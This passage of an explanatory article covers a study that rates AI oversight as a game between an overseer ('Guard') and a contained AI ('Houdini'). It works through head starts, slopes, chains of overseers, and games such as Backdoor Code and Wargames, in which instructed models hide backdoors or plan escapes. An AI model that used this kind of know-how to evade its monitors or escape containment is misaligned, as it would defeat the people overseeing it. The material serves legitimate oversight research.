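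keeper's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((*mD* − *h*)/400)).

For each point of general ability the contained system gains, the keeper loses *m* points in the game. Once the system reaches its ceiling in the game, the keeper's chance of winning stops falling. An even game such as chess is the special case where *h* is 0, *m* is 1 and the ceiling is out of reach.

The table gives the keeper's chance of winning with a 300-point head start for three slopes. It also includes a slope of 1 with a ceiling that the contained system reaches when it is 400 general points above the keeper, and an even game for comparison.

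| General gap | Slope 0 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1 with ceiling | Even game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 50.0% |
| 300 | 84.9% | 70.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| 400 | 84.9% | 64.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 9.1% |
| 600 | 84.9% | 50.0% | 15.1% | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 36.0% | 0.3% |

The keeper's head start, *h*, runs out when the gap reaches *h*/*m*, where *m* is the slope. That gap is 300 points at a slope of 1 and 600 at a slope of 0.5. At a slope of 0, the head start never runs out. Halving the slope postpones the point where the head start runs out as much as doubling the head start does, and it leaves the keeper better off at every gap beyond the new point.

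Some safeguards, such as a daily payment limit, have a slope near zero, while a screening program that has to judge answers probably has a positive slope. The slope is a property of the whole arrangement, so it can change when a keeper replaces one safeguard with another.

The size of the gap isn't enough to predict the result if the keeper's ability changes too. Suppose both sides gain 200 general points. If the keeper's slope is 1 and the contained system's is 0.5, the keeper gains 100 points on its opponent, although the general gap hasn't changed. In Backdoor Code, a similar improvement on both sides would help the Houdini instead.

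Even in the best column of the table, where the keeper has an 84.9% chance per contest, its chance of surviving five independent contests is 44%. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with the safety standards for other dangerous technologies, such as the US requirement that a nuclear reactor suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. To lose only one contest in 10,000, a keeper needs a lead of about 1,600 points in the game itself. A head start of 1,600 points would be enough at any gap if the slope were 0, but with a slope of 1, a keeper facing a gap of 400 would need 2,000 points, plus another point for every point by which the gap in general ability grew.

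### Chains of overseers

A chain of overseers breaks a large gap into smaller ones. To oversee a system 600 points above it, a Guard might first oversee one 300 points above it. If that goes well, the intermediate system becomes trusted and oversees the target. Each contest is easier than overseeing the target directly, but the Guard's side has to win all of them.

Suppose both roles have a slope of 1 and the Guard has a head start of *h*. With *n* equal links, each link has a gap of *D*/*n*, so the chance that every link holds is

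[1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *h*)/400)]^(−*n*).

| Number of links | Head start 300, gap 600 | Head start 300, gap 1,000 | No head start, gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 9.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 24.5% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 10.7% | 0.9% |

With no head start, the Guard is more likely to lose than win at every link, and each extra link is another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues prove that one link is always best in an even game with these slopes. Their calculations give the same result for games that favour the Houdini.

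With a head start, adding links helps up to a point. At a gap of 600, two links make each contest even, and a third makes the Guard the favourite in each. Beyond three, the easier contests don't make up for the extra chance of failure that each new link adds. A larger gap needs more links, but at a gap of 1,000 even the best chain succeeds only about one time in nine.

A chain helps much more when the Guard has a large head start. With a head start of 1,000 points and a general gap of 1,000, a single link succeeds about half the time, while a chain of six succeeds about 95% of the time. Engels and colleagues find some combinations of head start and gap in which a chain raises the Guard's chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the head start is very large, the best number of links is about one for every 174 points of general gap.

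They also found that for a fixed Houdini lead in the game, a larger general gap makes a chain more successful. This counterintuitive result follows from the definitions. Suppose Houdini leads the first Guard by 300 points in the game. If Houdini also has 300 more points of general ability, the game is even between equally able players, and the Guard's best chance of success is 15%. If Houdini needs 1,000 more general points to get the same lead, the Guard's role must be much easier at equal ability. There are then many intermediate models that the Guard's side can beat comfortably, and the best chain succeeds about 76% of the time.

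Chains don't help when the Houdini line is completely flat, because the first Guard still has to beat an opponent that plays as well as the final target. In Wargames, the line rises slightly, so extra links can make this first contest only a little easier. In Backdoor Code, two links are best for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, the Houdinis' steeper line puts them ahead, and a single link is best again.

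All of this assumes that a model that has been successfully overseen can be trusted to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues tested only single links, and they acknowledge that errors at different links may depend on each other. An overseer that misses a subtle fault in its successor may pass the fault up the whole chain. Similar models may also share a weakness, as three separately developed Go programs did with rings of stones. The chain's true success rate could then be well below the product of the separate rates. It could also be above that product if the conditions that help one link succeed tend to help the others.

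### How far can anyone extend the lines?

The general ratings of the models listed span 274 points, so even the 400-point results are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues say that oversight success falls quickly towards zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, except in Debate. A 1,000-point gap is more than three times the widest they could test, and the calculation assumes that neither side reaches a ceiling before then.

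In Backdoor Code, the Guard's win rate was nowhere near as low as the forecast 10% for any pair of models. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their altered programs worked. Among the working programs, Engels and colleagues found that those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard. This kind of improvement has to stop once nearly every program works. If a Guard misses 60% of working backdoors, the Houdini can't win more than 60% of its games unless it learns to hide them better. The forecast may be too pessimistic. But the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a much stronger model could hide one in a large piece of software.

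The flat Houdini line in Wargames may reflect a limit on the referee, called the Narrator. Gemini 2.0 Flash filled that role while also being one of the contestants, and it had to judge ChatGPT-4o, which had a higher general rating. If it couldn't tell an excellent escape plan from a good one, stronger Houdinis would get no credit for their better plans. A real computer network has no such limit. The players also only described what they would do, so a model could succeed in the game with a convincing plan that it couldn't carry out. Outside the game, a model that had found a real flaw wouldn't need to convince a narrator that its plan would work.

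In all four games, the Houdinis were following instructions. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to deceive, but many of the models they used were proprietary and couldn't be trained this way. Training could make a large difference. When Leela's developers trained it for odds games, it became much better at them without becoming better at ordinary chess. In the terms used here, such training raises the Houdini's line without changing its general ability. A keeper who measured the line using models without such training would overestimate their chances of winning.

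The general ratings are also unreliable. The AI research newsletter *Import AI 411* (Clark, 2025) reports on an audit of Chatbot Arena, covering two million comparisons, which found that the site let a few favoured companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested as many as 27 in one month. Random errors in the general ratings would tend to make every fitted slope look flatter than it is. But both roles use the same general ratings, so these errors can't easily explain why one role's line is steep and the other's flat in the same game. The comparison between roles is therefore more reliable than the slopes themselves.

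All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable. Nobody appears to have repeated the four games with newer models, though *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debate on its own. Newer models might fall on the same lines, or one side might have reached a ceiling that the older models were too weak to show.

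Clark drew a more practical lesson from the study. He thinks people will be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves if they limit how fast those systems act, and suggests that even a dull guard could watch a genius if the guard took 100 actions for each of the genius's. The study doesn't test this, because both sides in Wargames had five actions a month. The odds games give the idea some support, since extra thinking time helped the human players a great deal, although Leela still won most of its slow games at rook odds. Repeating the Wargames experiment with 500 actions for the Guard and five for the Houdini would show how much the extra actions help the Guard.
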